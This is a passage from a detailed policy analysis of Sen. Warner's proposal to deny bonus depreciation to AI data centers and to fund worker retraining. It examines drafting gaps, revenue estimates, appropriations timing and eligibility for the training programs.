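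The GPU requirement may exempt some of the largest AI sites from the tax. The bill defines a GPU as a circuit "designed to accelerate image rendering, graphics processing, and parallel computation tasks." Google and Amazon design AI chips that do calculations in parallel but aren't meant for graphics. Under a literal reading, a site with those chips and no GPUs would not be an AI data center. The IRS might argue that a single basic graphics chip somewhere in the building is enough to make it one, but a drafter could avoid the dispute by naming AI chips in general.

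The definition of AI is much broader. It comes from a 2020 law, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That covers chatbots, spam filters, fraud checks and software that chooses which ads to show. A data center could pass the 20 percent mark without running anything that most people would associate with lost office jobs.

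The bigger problem is that the 20 percent test has no defined measure. Suppose a data center has 1,000 racks. Of these, 120 are AI server racks, which each draw 100 kilowatts and cost $3 million. The other 880 are ordinary server racks, which each draw 10 kilowatts and cost $200,000.

| Way of measuring | AI's share | AI data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor space (racks) | 12% | No |
| Electricity | 58% | Yes |
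| Cost of equipment | 67% | Yes |

The racks cost $536 million in total, so at a 7 percent discount rate the choice of measure would be worth about $12 million to the owner. The owner's lawyers could make a good case for floor space, because the phrase "at least 20 percent of which" refers back to the structure. That measure would favor companies the most, because AI racks use so much power and cost so much for the area they occupy.

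Revenue would be a poor measure for sites with no outside customers. Computing time would fit the bill's purpose better but would be hard to check, because a cloud company may rent the same GPUs to an AI developer one day and a film studio the next without knowing exactly what either runs.

Electricity is the most practical of these measures. An owner could add up the maximum power draw of its AI servers and divide the total by the maximum draw of all its computing equipment. An auditor could check both figures against purchase records and the manufacturers' specifications. The rule would still have to count some GPUs as AI equipment even when customers used them for something else.

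The 20 percent line also creates a sharp jump in cost. If AI uses 19 percent of a site with $1 billion of equipment, one more percentage point would cost the owner about $23 million, because the rule would then apply to everything in the building. The owner might therefore cap AI at 19 percent and put the next AI servers in another mixed building.

Because the definition includes a "group of such structures," owners could also argue about where a site begins and ends. If a campus has ten equal buildings, and one runs only AI while the rest run none, that building is an AI data center when considered alone. But AI's share of the whole group is 10 percent, so the owner could claim that nothing on the campus counts. With only five buildings, the share would be 20 percent, and the owner would want the IRS to look at each building separately. The bill doesn't specify which approach to use.

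A drafter could avoid most of these disputes by denying bonus depreciation to AI servers, wherever they are. No one would have to classify buildings or stay under a threshold, and ordinary servers would keep the tax break. Companies would still argue about which chips count as AI chips, but that is one question for the whole industry, while the present draft would raise several at every site. A chip-based rule would raise less money from each site, however, because it would not cover cooling, generators or ordinary computers.

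Wyden's plan has no AI test, but it would require deciding what counts as a new data center. The August white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) covers assets bought "to build and supply a new data center." A company that filled an old data center with new AI servers might keep the deduction under Wyden's plan but would lose it under Warner's rule.

### Changes after the first year

A company claims bonus depreciation once, in the year the equipment goes into use. The fund bill has no provision for a site whose use changes later. A company could open a data center with AI at 15 percent of its use, deduct $1 billion of equipment at once, and raise AI's share to 60 percent the following year. Servers added after the site passed the threshold would not qualify for the tax break, but the company would keep its deduction on the first $1 billion.

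The risk is greatest with GPUs, because they can do other work. An owner could rent them out for scientific simulations or film effects until the tax year ended, then switch them to AI. The owner could also start the servers in an ordinary data center and move them to an AI site later.

Tax law already has a remedy for this, called recapture. If equipment stops meeting the conditions for a tax break, the company has to add some of the earlier deduction back to its income. Section 168, for example, has a recapture rule for biofuel plants. It also requires bonus depreciation to be counted under a separate recapture rule for property such as business cars. Warner's bill has no comparable rule.

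In the $1 billion example, the company would have deducted $1 billion in the first year instead of the $200 million allowed by the ordinary schedule. If the site became an AI data center in the second year, a simple recapture rule would add the extra $800 million back to the company's taxable income and tax it at 21 percent. The company would owe the $168 million it had avoided and could then take the remaining deductions over time. Charging interest for the year's delay would remove any remaining advantage.

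Recapture would have to cover several years to work, since a company could otherwise wait until the second year was over. Owners would also need to keep records of their AI use long after claiming the deduction. A rule based on AI chips would not require those records, because the chip stays the same whatever its owner does with it.

### Leased data centers

Often one company owns a data center or its equipment and another uses it. Leasing could have offered an easy way around the rule, as it did for utilities. Burton describes proposed IRS rules from 2020 that let a leasing company that wasn't itself a utility claim bonus depreciation on equipment it rented to one.

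Warner's wording makes this harder because his exclusion depends on where the equipment is used. A leasing company whose servers sit in an AI data center should therefore lose the tax break, whatever its business. But the utilities' exclusion also referred to how the property was used, and the IRS still allowed the deduction. A drafter could settle the matter by stating that the exclusion applies to owners, landlords and tenants.

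Instead, the bill adds a separate rule for AI data centers that are "subject to a lease," by reference to a Treasury regulation old enough to have special terms for leases signed between March 1971 and April 1973. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the owner of leased property generally classifies it as if the tenant owned it, regardless of the lease's length. The classification determines how many years the owner takes to write off the property. If the classification depends on the type of property, as with trucks, the tenant's business doesn't matter.

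This rule would probably change little for servers, which are on the five-year schedule no matter who uses them. It might matter more for power and cooling equipment, whose schedule can depend on the user's business. The regulation's lease provision doesn't mention bonus depreciation, so it would do little to stop a leasing company that found a gap in the main exclusion.

The tenant may pay for the change in either case. When the IRS let leasing companies keep the deduction in 2020, it reasoned that doing so might lower rents for the equipment. If so, taking the deduction away from AI data centers should raise rents, and the AI company renting the servers would pay some of the $23 million.

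### The start date and the five-year end

The exclusion would apply to equipment placed in service after the bill becomes law. Under the regulation above, equipment is in service once it is ready and available for its assigned job. Servers still in boxes wouldn't be in service, so companies with large orders would hurry to install them before the president signed the bill.

The fund bill makes no exception for equipment that companies have already ordered. A company might sign a contract in 2026 expecting to deduct the whole price, then receive the servers in 2027 after the rule had changed. The 2025 tax law based eligibility on the contract date instead. Warner could do the same, but that would exempt every company with a long-term order and leave the Fund with much less money at the start. A compromise would be to protect contracts signed before July 21, 2026, when Warner introduced the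 bill and companies could first read its terms.

Companies would also have a reason to delay installing servers near the end of the five years. Servers put into use the day before the period ended would follow the slow schedule, while those put into use the day after could get the full deduction. The gain from waiting would still be about $23 million on $1 billion. In the model data center from Michel's critique of Wyden's tax, a $1 billion investment brought in $220 million a year, so $23 million is a little over five weeks of revenue. Few companies would leave servers idle for a year for that gain, but many would postpone an installation planned for the last few weeks.

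Congress could make the jump less abrupt by restoring the deduction in steps, much as it once cut the deduction by 20 percentage points a year. If the deductible share rose from zero to 20 percent, then 40, and so on, each step would be worth less than $5 million on $1 billion of servers, and hardly any company would delay buying them for that. But the rule would then last longer than the five years Warner promised.

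The fund bill also leaves unclear whether the tax change would end. Its closing section ends "the authority provided by section 3" after five years. For the worker programs, it ends both the authority and "the amendments made by section 2." Lawyers tend to assume that such differences in wording are deliberate. One could argue that the Treasury's authority to move money into the Fund would expire but the amendment to the tax code would stay. AI data centers would then lose bonus depreciation permanently, and after five years the revenue would go to the government's general budget.

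Warner almost certainly didn't intend this, since the provision is headed "Bonus depreciation" and his office has called the Fund temporary. Under another part of the bill, the labor secretary would review whether to extend, modify or terminate the tax change. That part might have helped, but it adds to the confusion by calling the law the "National Workforce Transition Fund of 2024," which is the wrong name and year. Both problems are easy to fix. Until 2025, section 168(k) listed the dates by which equipment had to go into use, and Warner's new entry could do the same.

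### The green-building exception

Apart from the LEED exception, the U.S. Senate text of the disclosure bill defines an AI data center in nearly the same way, including the unexplained 20 percent. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency could jointly approve an alternative to LEED Gold and Platinum that is at least as strict. The disclosure bill does not expire after five years, so both the exclusion and the exception would be permanent.

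For a profitable company, the certificate would be worth about $23 million per $1 billion of servers. The company could earn that again each time it replaced the servers. Many owners would probably find the certificate worth the cost. If most of them did, the disclosure bill would improve some buildings but raise little revenue.

A new building normally gets its certificate after construction, when the owner can document the finished work. The bill doesn't make clear whether the owner could deduct the full price for the first year if the servers went into use in November and the certificate arrived in March. The bill also defines LEED as the "most recent version" of the rating system, so a building that earned Gold under an older version might not qualify, even if the owner had begun the process before the new one came out.

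A certified data center can still use an enormous amount of power, and certification does not depend on how the center affects jobs. An owner could qualify with good cooling and recycled materials whether its customers used the servers to design drugs or to replace accountants.

### Reporting duties and fines

The disclosure bill's reporting rules and its tax rule would cover different groups of data centers. The reporting rules would apply to any data center that needs at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI, although ARLnow described them as applying to large AI data centers. Federal data centers would follow separate rules. The tax rule has no minimum size, so a 5-megawatt AI data center without a certificate would lose bonus depreciation but would not have to file reports. A 100-megawatt data center for ordinary websites would have to file reports and would keep bonus depreciation.

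Operators would report each year on:

- **Water:** gallons used each month, where the water came from, and any long-term rights to it.
- **Electricity:** monthly use, peak demand, power generated on site, long-term power contracts, and greenhouse gas emissions.
- **Backup power:** the type and capacity of the equipment, fuel stored on site, hours of use, and emissions.
- **Location:** state rules on how far the buildings must be from neighboring property, and any exceptions the operator received.

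They would also report two standard efficiency measures, which divide a site's total energy use and its water use by the energy its computers use. Reports would go to states that volunteered to collect them, and otherwise directly to the two federal agencies.

Data center developers often ask local officials and utilities to sign confidentiality agreements. Under the disclosure bill, these agreements could not block disclosure of the required information, even if state contract law would normally enforce them. Federal agencies could also ask a utility for the same data, which would let them check what the operator had reported.

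An operator that negligently failed to file a report would face a fine of up to $50,000 a day. The limit would rise to $100,000 a day if it knowingly failed to file or knowingly filed false or misleading information. A company that refused to report for a year could therefore owe as much as $36.5 million, which is more than it would lose by giving up bonus depreciation on $1 billion of servers. But the tax break wouldn't depend on the reports, so a company with a Gold certificate could miss every deadline, pay the fines and still deduct the cost of its servers immediately.

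Operators of existing data centers would have 180 days after the bill became law to file their first reports. The agencies would have the same 180 days to decide on a standard format, so operators might have to file before knowing how to fill the reports in. Giving them 90 days to file after the format came out would solve this.

None of these reports would show how much of a site's computing was for AI, the one figure the IRS would need to apply the 20 percent test. Operators would already be reporting their electricity use, so a drafter could have them add the share that goes to AI servers and use the same number for taxes.

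### If Congress passed both bills

The two bills amend the same lines of the tax code. Each adds an entry (C) to the list in paragraph (9), a paragraph (11) that defines an AI data center, and a subsection (o) on leases. If Congress passed both without changes, the code would contain two definitions of an AI data center, only one of which has the LEED exception.

If both entries applied, a Gold certificate would bring no tax benefit while the fund bill's exclusion lasted. But the owner of a certified site could argue that the more specific definition should apply, or the later one if Congress passed the disclosure bill second. If that argument succeeded, the certificate would protect the deduction under both bills.

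The order in which the bills pass could also affect the Fund's income. Each year, the Treasury would give the Fund an amount equal to the extra revenue that the fund bill's own tax changes raised. If the disclosure bill were already law, uncertified data centers would have lost the deduction anyway, so the fund bill would add only the revenue from certified ones.

For example, suppose profitable companies buy $10 billion worth of servers in a year, $4 billion of it for sites with Gold or Platinum certificates. The extra first-year tax is 16.8 percent of the price, as in the earlier example:

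| What Congress does | First-year amount for the Fund |
|---|---|
| Passes only the fund bill | $1.68 billion |
| Passes the disclosure bill first, and both exclusions apply | $672 million |
| Passes both, and the LEED exception overrides the fund bill | $1.01 billion at most |

In the second case, companies would still pay the full $1.68 billion, but about $1 billion of it would go to the general budget. In the third, the Fund might get less than $1.01 billion if the Treasury credited some of the revenue to the disclosure bill.

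Congress could prevent this by writing one definition for both bills and giving the Fund all the revenue from excluding AI data centers, whichever law raised it. It would still have to decide what a certificate is worth. It could, for example, let certified sites deduct half the price immediately and the rest on the normal schedule. On $1 billion of servers, the owner would then keep about $12 million as a reward for earning the certificate, and the Fund would receive $84 million in the first year, half of what it would receive from an uncertified site.

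## Estimating how much money the tax would raise

The Tax Foundation, which opposes Warner's tax change, has published the most detailed public estimate of its revenue. Lautz and colleagues calculated in August 2026 that the change would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. But they modeled the disclosure bill, which exempts LEED-certified buildings, has no end date and creates no worker fund. Adapted to the fund bill, their figures imply about $33 billion for the Fund over five years. The government would then lose nearly all of that over the next five years, as companies claimed the postponed deductions.

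### The Tax Foundation's estimate

The Tax Foundation (2026) describes itself as a nonpartisan nonprofit that promotes tax policies favorable to economic growth. According to InfluenceWatch's *Tax Foundation*, it belongs to a network of free-market groups, and some of its board and staff have Republican ties. It wants all businesses to be able to deduct investments immediately, so it has a reason to emphasize the costs of Warner's rule. But it published its main assumptions, so anyone who disagrees can substitute others.

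The conventional revenue estimate holds the size of the economy fixed, while the dynamic estimate allows for a slightly smaller economy, in which the government collects less income and payroll tax.

| Year | Conventional (billions) | Dynamic (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $6.9 | $6.9 |
| 2028 | $6.4 | $6.4 |
| 2029 | $6.3 | $5.6 |
| 2030 | $6.4 | $5.4 |
| 2031 | $3.7 | $2.5 |
| 2032 | $1.9 | $0.5 |
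| 2033 | $0.6 | −$1.1 |
| 2034 | −$0.3 | −$2.1 |
| 2035 | −$0.8 | −$2.7 |
| 2036 | −$1.1 | −$3.1 |
| **Total** | **$29.9** | **$18.2** |

Revenue falls because part of each year's gain is tax that companies would otherwise have paid later. In 2028, companies would pay extra tax on that year's new servers, but they would also claim deductions left over from the servers they bought in 2027. The extra tax exceeds the savings from leftover deductions as long as purchases grow quickly, but once growth stops, those savings catch up with the extra tax. Lautz and colleagues assume that the affected investment grows 20.5 percent a year through 2030, then gradually returns to its 2027 share of all spending on information and communication technology.

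They also ran a low and a high case:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers that pass the 20 percent AI test | 35% | 50% | 70% |
| Of those, share with LEED Gold or Platinum | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Investment affected in 2027 | $37.9 billion | $65.0 billion | $101.1 billion |
| Conventional revenue, 2027–2036 | $17.5 billion | $29.9 billion | $46.6 billion |
| Dynamic revenue, 2027–2036 | $11.1 billion | $18.2 billion | $27.9 billion |

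All three cases start from about $144 billion of data center investment in 2027, which is the affected investment divided by the two percentages. In the central case, for example, $65 billion ÷ 0.5 ÷ 0.9 is $144 billion. The range therefore covers uncertainty about which data centers the rule would cover, but not about how much companies will spend on data centers overall.

Neither Warner bill appears to have an official revenue estimate. In October 2025, the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), whose staff estimate the cost of tax bills for Congress, estimated that restoring bonus depreciation for all industries would cost $362.7 billion over ten years, but it gave no separate figure for data centers. Public Citizen (2026) suggested in August that the committee's staff calculate one, but the Senate Finance Committee release on Wyden's October package, which would also end the tax break for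 data centers, didn't include a revenue estimate.

The companies may provide better numbers. In September, Senate Democrats asked Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft how much the 2025 tax law had reduced their taxes on AI investments (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). Full answers would show how much equipment the companies actually write off.

### A check on the first year

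A simple calculation gives a higher figure for 2027 than the Tax Foundation does. Losing bonus depreciation delays 80 percent of the deduction beyond the first year, so at the 21 percent corporate tax rate the extra tax would be:

$65 billion × 80 percent × 21 percent = $10.9 billion

The Tax Foundation's estimate of $6.9 billion is 37 percent lower. Lautz and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their model assumes that some eligible companies don't claim bonus depreciation. The Tax Foundation bases the share that don't on tax data from 2007 to 2013, when the deduction was temporary and usually covered only half the price of equipment. If companies claimed it on 63 percent of the affected equipment, that alone would explain the gap. Profitable hyperscalers probably claim it much more often now, in which case the Tax Foundation's estimate is too low.

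The corporate minimum tax could also explain much of the gap. Corporations with average profits above $1 billion must pay at least 15 percent of an adjusted version of the profit they report to investors, according to Brookings' *Do existing tax rules weaken OBBBA's pro-investment incentives?* Bonus depreciation reduces that adjusted profit too, so a company that owes the minimum tax might lose only 15 cents for each dollar of delayed deductions, instead of 21. If that were true of every affected company, the 2027 figure would be $7.8 billion, fairly close to the Tax Foundation's. Meta, one of the largest builders, has acknowledged that it may never use some of its stored-up tax benefits because of the minimum tax, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Corporate Investment Is Undermined by Tax Rules*.

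Some companies also have too little profit to owe more tax right away. Without bonus depreciation, they would have smaller losses to deduct in future years, and the government would collect the difference once they became profitable. This would fit the way the gap between the estimates narrows over time. For 2030, the Tax Foundation's estimate of $6.4 billion is only 20 percent lower than the simple method's figure of about $8.0 billion.

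The Tax Foundation also scales down its investment data to remove S corporations, whose owners pay tax on the profits on their own returns. That adjustment should matter little for data centers, because ordinary corporations claimed 85 percent of the technology industry's bonus depreciation in 2022, according to the Joint Committee's figures.

### Whether $144 billion is too low

The Tax Foundation's starting total for 2027 looks small next to what the largest companies are spending. Lautz and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few hyperscalers will make $581 billion in capital investments in 2026, and the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff put this year's hyperscaler spending on data centers at roughly $700 billion. The Tax Foundation's total is about a fifth of the second figure, even though it should also include smaller builders.

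The rule wouldn't apply to much of the $700 billion. Some of it pays for data centers abroad. Land and building shells don't qualify for bonus depreciation anyway, and equipment doesn't count until it is in service. If, for illustration, 70 percent of the spending were in the United States and 60 percent of that went to eligible equipment that entered service within the year, the rule would cover $294 billion, twice the Tax Foundation's total.

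Older tax data suggest the same thing. Technology corporations claimed about $129 billion of bonus depreciation in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. That figure covers all their equipment, including phone networks and chip factories, though it may leave out a company like Amazon if it lists itself as a retailer. A total of $144 billion for data centers would have been plausible in 2022, but construction has grown enormously since.

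The 50 percent share for AI may also be low, since many data centers now under construction are meant for AI. However, some owners could arrange their buildings to stay under the 20 percent threshold.

### What the Fund would receive

The fund bill has no LEED exception, so the 10 percent of qualifying data centers that the central case leaves out would also owe the tax. Dividing the Tax Foundation's conventional figures by 0.9 to include these data centers raises the total for the first five years from $29.7 billion to $33.0 billion.

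The same adjustment gives about $23 billion in the low case and $46 billion in the high case. If the starting total were twice as large, as in the example above, the central figure would be about $67 billion. These estimates all assume that the rule takes effect at the start of 2027, which is now very unlikely, and that companies don't postpone purchases until it ends.

The years after 2031 need a separate calculation, because the disclosure bill would keep denying the deduction to new equipment and the fund bill would stop. In this rough version, all the equipment is on the five-year schedule and purchases level off after 2030:

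| Year | Revenue credited to the Fund (billions) | Change in total federal revenue (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $7.7 | +$7.7 |
| 2028 | $7.1 | +$7.1 |
| 2029 | $7.0 | +$7.0 |
| 2030 | $7.1 | +$7.1 |
| 2031 | $4.1 | +$4.1 |
| 2032 | 0 | −$14 |
| 2033 | 0 | −$9 |
| 2034 | 0 | −$6 |
| 2035 | 0 | −$3 |
| 2036 | 0 | −$1 |
| **Total** | **$33** | **About zero** |

The drop in 2032 is steep because companies can again deduct the full price of new servers while still claiming deductions on everything they bought in the previous five years.

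The Fund might not receive all of the final year's money. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Treasury transfers each year's extra revenue after that year ends, and the transfers stop five years after the bill becomes law. If the Treasury made its last transfer a few months before that date, some or all of the $4.1 billion would stay in the general budget. A drafter could prevent this by allowing one more transfer.

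### Who pays in the end

The fund bill would not require the Fund to return money when revenue turns negative. The general budget would absorb the loss, so the Treasury would have to borrow about $33 billion more, or Congress would have to raise other taxes or cut spending.

Receiving the money early lets the government borrow less in the meantime, which at a 4 percent interest rate is worth about $5 billion in 2027 dollars. AI companies would ultimately pay only this amount, roughly a sixth of what the Fund would receive, and taxpayers in general would cover the rest. Warner argues that tech companies should help pay for the transition, but under the fund bill they would do so only to a limited extent.

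A much smaller tax could do better by this measure. Leddy reports that Salinas's electricity tax would raise $1.76 billion a year, or $8.8 billion over five years. The total would be about $7 billion if her figure doesn't already account for the income tax companies would save by deducting the electricity tax. The Fund would have far less to spend, but the government would not have to give the money back.

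Making the exclusion permanent would also raise the ten-year total from zero to about $33 billion, because deductions on new purchases would keep being delayed as the earlier delayed deductions came due. That would cover everything the Fund received in its first five years. Since this $33 billion could depend on the confusing clause about whether the tax change expires, Congress should clarify the clause before asking for an official estimate.

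Even a permanent exclusion raises money mainly while AI investment is growing. Lautz and colleagues stress that none of their cases produces a lasting increase in revenue. The 2025 tax law had the opposite effect on timing. York explains in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA* that larger immediate deductions reduce corporate tax revenue for a few years, but that it recovers by the end of the decade. Warner's rule would offset part of that drop and cause a new one after 2031.

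### Investment and growth

Lautz and colleagues warn that Warner's rule could drive AI investment overseas. Delaying the deductions costs a profitable company about 2.3 percent of the price of its servers, or 1.7 percent at the 5 percent discount rate the Tax Foundation uses in its model. Cost differences between sites can easily be larger. Texas offers data centers a 50 or 75 percent cut in property tax for ten years, and Nevada offers up to 75 percent for as long as twenty years, according to Bloomberg Government. At Henrico County's current rate, a 75 percent cut in the tax on $1 billion of new equipment would save $19.5 million in the first year, nearly as much as the $23 million that Warner's rule would cost in total.

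Companies also choose sites for reasons other than tax. The Tax Foundation's advice to states lists available land, electricity costs, grid reliability and climate, but adds that heavy taxes can deter investors even where everything else is favorable. Lautz and colleagues expect the United States to attract more AI investment than other countries, which suggests that it has advantages a 2 percent change in cost would not erase. Moving abroad also would not restore the deduction.

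Wyden's staff claimed that his plan, which is much tougher than Warner's, "will not end data center development," Roundtable Weekly reported. They cited the size of the current boom as evidence. Michel thinks Wyden's plan could end new construction, but his argument is about its tax on revenue, which Warner's bills don't have.

Smaller companies are more likely to cut back. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) reviewed the research on bonus depreciation and found that it increases investment mostly at small firms and firms short of cash. For them, the extra $168 million in tax due in the first year on $1 billion of servers may matter more than the $23 million they lose over the whole period. A hyperscaler can pay the extra first-year tax from its profits or borrow the money cheaply. A smaller, profitable data center company might have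 to buy fewer servers, and the hyperscalers could take some of its customers.

Warner's rule would not change how companies deduct interest, so those that borrow to build would keep another tax advantage. The Congressional Research Service finds that the tax system heavily favors debt-financed investments because companies can deduct the interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that this subsidizes borrowing for AI data centers and adds to financial risk.

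The Fund would lose little money even if companies reacted fairly strongly to the tax. If they cut their affected investment by 4.6 percent, twice the percentage increase in cost, the Fund would lose about $1.5 billion of its $33 billion.

In the Tax Foundation's model, the tax shrinks the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run, which is under $15 billion a year in an economy of about $30 trillion. This small reduction accounts for the whole $11.7 billion difference between the conventional and dynamic estimates, so the assumptions behind it matter. The model treats the United States as fully open to foreign capital and assumes that investors' after-tax returns always go back to their original level. If a tax reduces returns, investment falls until they recover, and workers produce and earn less because they have less equipment. If investors had fewer good alternatives to American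 data centers, less money would leave and the loss would be smaller.

The fund bill should also do less lasting damage than the disclosure bill, because companies would get the full deduction back after five years. With the dynamic figures for those years and no LEED exception, the Fund would receive about $30 billion, compared with $33 billion under the conventional estimate. Neither figure includes the extra tax people would pay if retraining helped them find better jobs. The Tax Foundation had no reason to model this for a bill that doesn't pay for training.

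### Money per worker

The Fund would receive an average of $6.6 billion a year in the central case, $4.6 billion in the low case and $9.2 billion in the high one. Because nobody has a reliable count of workers displaced by AI, the amount available for each can only be a range:

| Workers helped each year | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $46,000 | $66,000 | $92,000 |
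| 500,000 | $9,200 | $13,200 | $18,400 |
| 1 million | $4,600 | $6,600 | $9,200 |
| 2 million | $2,300 | $3,300 | $4,600 |
| 5 million | $900 | $1,300 | $1,800 |

The figure in the top row is close to the number of AI layoffs one advocacy group had counted by April. McKinsey forecasts that 11 million people will leave declining occupations over a decade. That is 1.1 million a year, and the Fund would have about $6,000 for each of them. The bottom row is closer to the kind of disruption Warner has described, and at that scale the Fund could pay for little more than advice and a short course per worker.

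These amounts are upper limits, since the Fund would also pay for administration, labor market data and grants to employers. If a quarter of the money went to those purposes, the $6,600 in the middle row would fall to about $4,950. Eligibility matters even more, because many people whom AI has not displaced could also qualify.

The Fund would still be large by the standards of federal job training. In fiscal 2024, Congress provided about $2.9 billion for WIOA's main grants to states, which serve adults, young people and dislocated workers. About $1.1 billion of that was for dislocated workers. If WIOA funding stays near that level, adding the Fund's $6.6 billion a year would more than triple the total, and even the low case would more than double it. The Senate text requires the Fund to add to other training money rather than replace it, but a future Congress looking for savings could still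 cut the older grants.

The timing of the revenue would also be awkward. The Fund would earn the most from 2027, when the local boards had barely started to expand, and only $4.1 billion from 2031, the end of the period in which Warner expects the worst disruption. If a million people needed help each year, the amount for each would fall from $7,700 to $4,100. The Treasury could invest early revenue until the Fund needed it, but the worker programs would also close after five years, so the savings would have to be spent by then.

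## Getting the money to workers

Companies would pay the extra tax into the government's general budget. Once a year, the Treasury would estimate how much revenue the tax change had added over the previous 12 months and move that amount into the Fund. Congress would have to approve the spending before the labor secretary could award any of it. Most of the money would then pass through states, local workforce boards or colleges before reaching workers.

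The Treasury has to estimate the yearly amount, because a tax return shows what a company paid, not what it would have paid with bonus depreciation. The U.S. Senate text lets the Treasury choose the method but includes no procedure for correcting a transfer that is too large or too small. A drafter could add one by letting the Treasury adjust the next transfer.

### How many transfers fit into five years

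The transfers and the worker programs would both end five years after the bill became law. At most five yearly transfers fit into that time, and the Treasury's choice of date would affect how useful they are. Suppose the president signs the bill on July 1, 2027:

| Yearly transfer date | Transfers | Revenue they cover | Time left to spend the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1 | 2027 to 2031 | 4 years, 3 months | 9 months |
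| January 1 | 2028 to 2032 | 4 years, 6 months | 6 months |
| July 1 | 2028 to 2032 | 5 years | None |

The labor secretary could rely on four transfers and might just have time to spend a fifth. Allowing another transfer after the cut-off would not help unless the programs also ran longer. Drafters could keep the tax change at five years and let the programs run for seven. The bill also needs a rule for people who are partway through a course when the programs end, and another for any money left in the Fund.

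### The vote to spend the money

The labor secretary could use the Fund only "to the extent provided for by appropriation Acts," so Congress would have to vote, normally every year, to release the tax money before it could pay for anyone's training.

Getting the money to workers can take a long time. Congress passed this year's job training budget on February 3, four months after the fiscal year began, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026). States could start using part of their grants for adults and dislocated workers in July and the rest in October. If the Treasury made its transfers each October, the Fund would get its first full year of revenue in October 2028. On this year's schedule, career centers would begin to receive that money in July 2029, two years after the president signed the bill.

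Congress could also release less than the Fund holds. The Treasury would invest the rest in government bonds, so the government would borrow it back and spend it on other things. If the Fund received $7 billion and Congress released $2 billion, AI companies would still pay the full tax, but less than a third of it would reach the worker programs.

A drafter could avoid this by making the money available without another vote. The appropriations committees might object to losing their yearly control over it. A milder version would release the money automatically if Congress had not acted by a certain date. Congress could also put some ordinary budget money into the Fund at the start, which the bill allows but doesn't require. Kelly's rival bill would do this with $30 billion.

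### The board and the labor secretary

In the July framework, Sen. Mark Warner's office wrote that a National Workforce Transition Board would administer the Fund's money and pay for the programs. Under his bill, however, the labor secretary would make the decisions and the Board would only give advice.

The labor secretary would head the Board, which would also include the commerce and education secretaries. A third of the other members would come from business, a third from labor groups, and a third from government, workforce boards and colleges. The labor secretary would appoint them to five-year terms after consulting the other two secretaries. The bill doesn't set the number of members or a deadline for appointing them.

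Each year, the Board would publish a national strategy that assesses AI's effect on work, forecasts which skills employers will need and recommends how much to spend on each program. The labor secretary could ignore the recommendations without giving a reason. If Warner wants business and labor to have real influence, the bill could require the secretary to publicly explain any large departure from the Board's spending recommendations.

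### Who comes first

For most of the programs, the labor secretary would have to give priority to people who face job loss or another disruption at work, need help getting into a stable job, and belong to at least one of six groups:

- people receiving unemployment benefits
- dislocated workers
- workers whose hours, pay or job opportunities have fallen substantially
- recent high school or college graduates and entry-level workers facing a decline in hiring
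- workers in occupations, industries or regions that the secretary considers exposed to AI, other new technology or falling demand for labor
- workers trying to move into fields where employers need people

In March, Warner talked most about the fourth group. He said a major law firm had told him it was not hiring first-year associates because AI could do much of their work, according to TechCrunch's *A 'pound of flesh' from data centers* (2026). A law graduate who never got an offer from that firm would have no layoff notice but would still qualify for priority.

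The last two groups are so broad that they weaken the other four. The secretary could list whole regions as exposed, and anyone worried about an office job who wanted to become a nurse could claim to be moving into a field with openings. The six groups have no order among them. A local board with money for 100 people and 1,000 applicants, all of whom had priority, would get little help from the bill in choosing. (The fifth group also includes workers exposed to "animation," presumably a slip for "automation.")

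### No need to prove that AI was the cause

The secretary would identify the priority groups from evidence such as unemployment claims, wage records and trends in entry-level hiring. Workers would not have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of their trouble.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lost jobs because of foreign trade, worked differently. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state official had to petition the Department of Labor. The department then investigated whether imports had contributed to the layoffs or the company had moved the work abroad. Individual workers could apply for help only after the department had certified their group. The department's authority to certify new groups lapsed in July 2022.

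A strict test of what caused a job loss can keep workers from getting aid. Under the program's original 1962 law, imports had to be the major factor in the job losses, and the government approved no workers until 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974 so that imports had to have "contributed importantly" to the losses but could be less important than another cause.

Such a test would be harder to apply to AI. Investigators can compare a factory's sales with imports of the same product, but no comparable record shows that a bank has given its analysts' work to a language model. Graduates looking for a first job would do worst, since they have no former employer to investigate. Dropping the test also saves workers months of waiting, and the government doesn't have to decide whether AI is causing job losses, which economists still dispute.

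The disadvantage is that much of the money would go to people whom AI has not harmed. At the current unemployment rate of about 4 percent, roughly 7 million Americans are out of work, and a large share of them would fit one of the six groups. If the Fund had $6.6 billion a year, as in the central estimate, and divided it among all 7 million, each would get less than $1,000 a year. Warner could defend this on the grounds that a laid-off clerk needs help whatever the reason, but that defense is harder to reconcile with his argument that AI companies should pay because AI is causing the disruption.

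The bill forbids officials from requiring workers to prove that AI was the sole or primary cause of their job loss, but officials could still require proof that it was one cause among several. That is close to the test Trade Adjustment Assistance used after 1974. If the drafters want no test at all, the bill should say that workers need not show any connection to AI.

### Training accounts

The individual training accounts would still work like vouchers for approved courses. Career center staff would still decide whether an applicant needs training to get a job that pays enough to live on, or as much as their last job did.

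The fund bill would drop two of the existing conditions. Under the current rules, published on GovInfo, the accounts can pay only for what other grants don't cover, including Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students. Local boards must also give priority to low-income people and those with weak basic skills when they spend their adult grants. Without these rules, a former bank employee with some savings could get an account more easily. But the Fund might also pay tuition that a Pell Grant would have covered, even though the bill has a general rule that the Fund's money must add to other spending. A drafter could waive the income priority and still require students to use their Pell Grants first.

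Schools would have to report to the local area how many students finish, find work and earn more. The grants would pay for training, but the bill doesn't mention the staff who interview applicants. Doubling a career center's money for courses without adding counselors might just make applicants wait longer.

### Which places would get the training-account money

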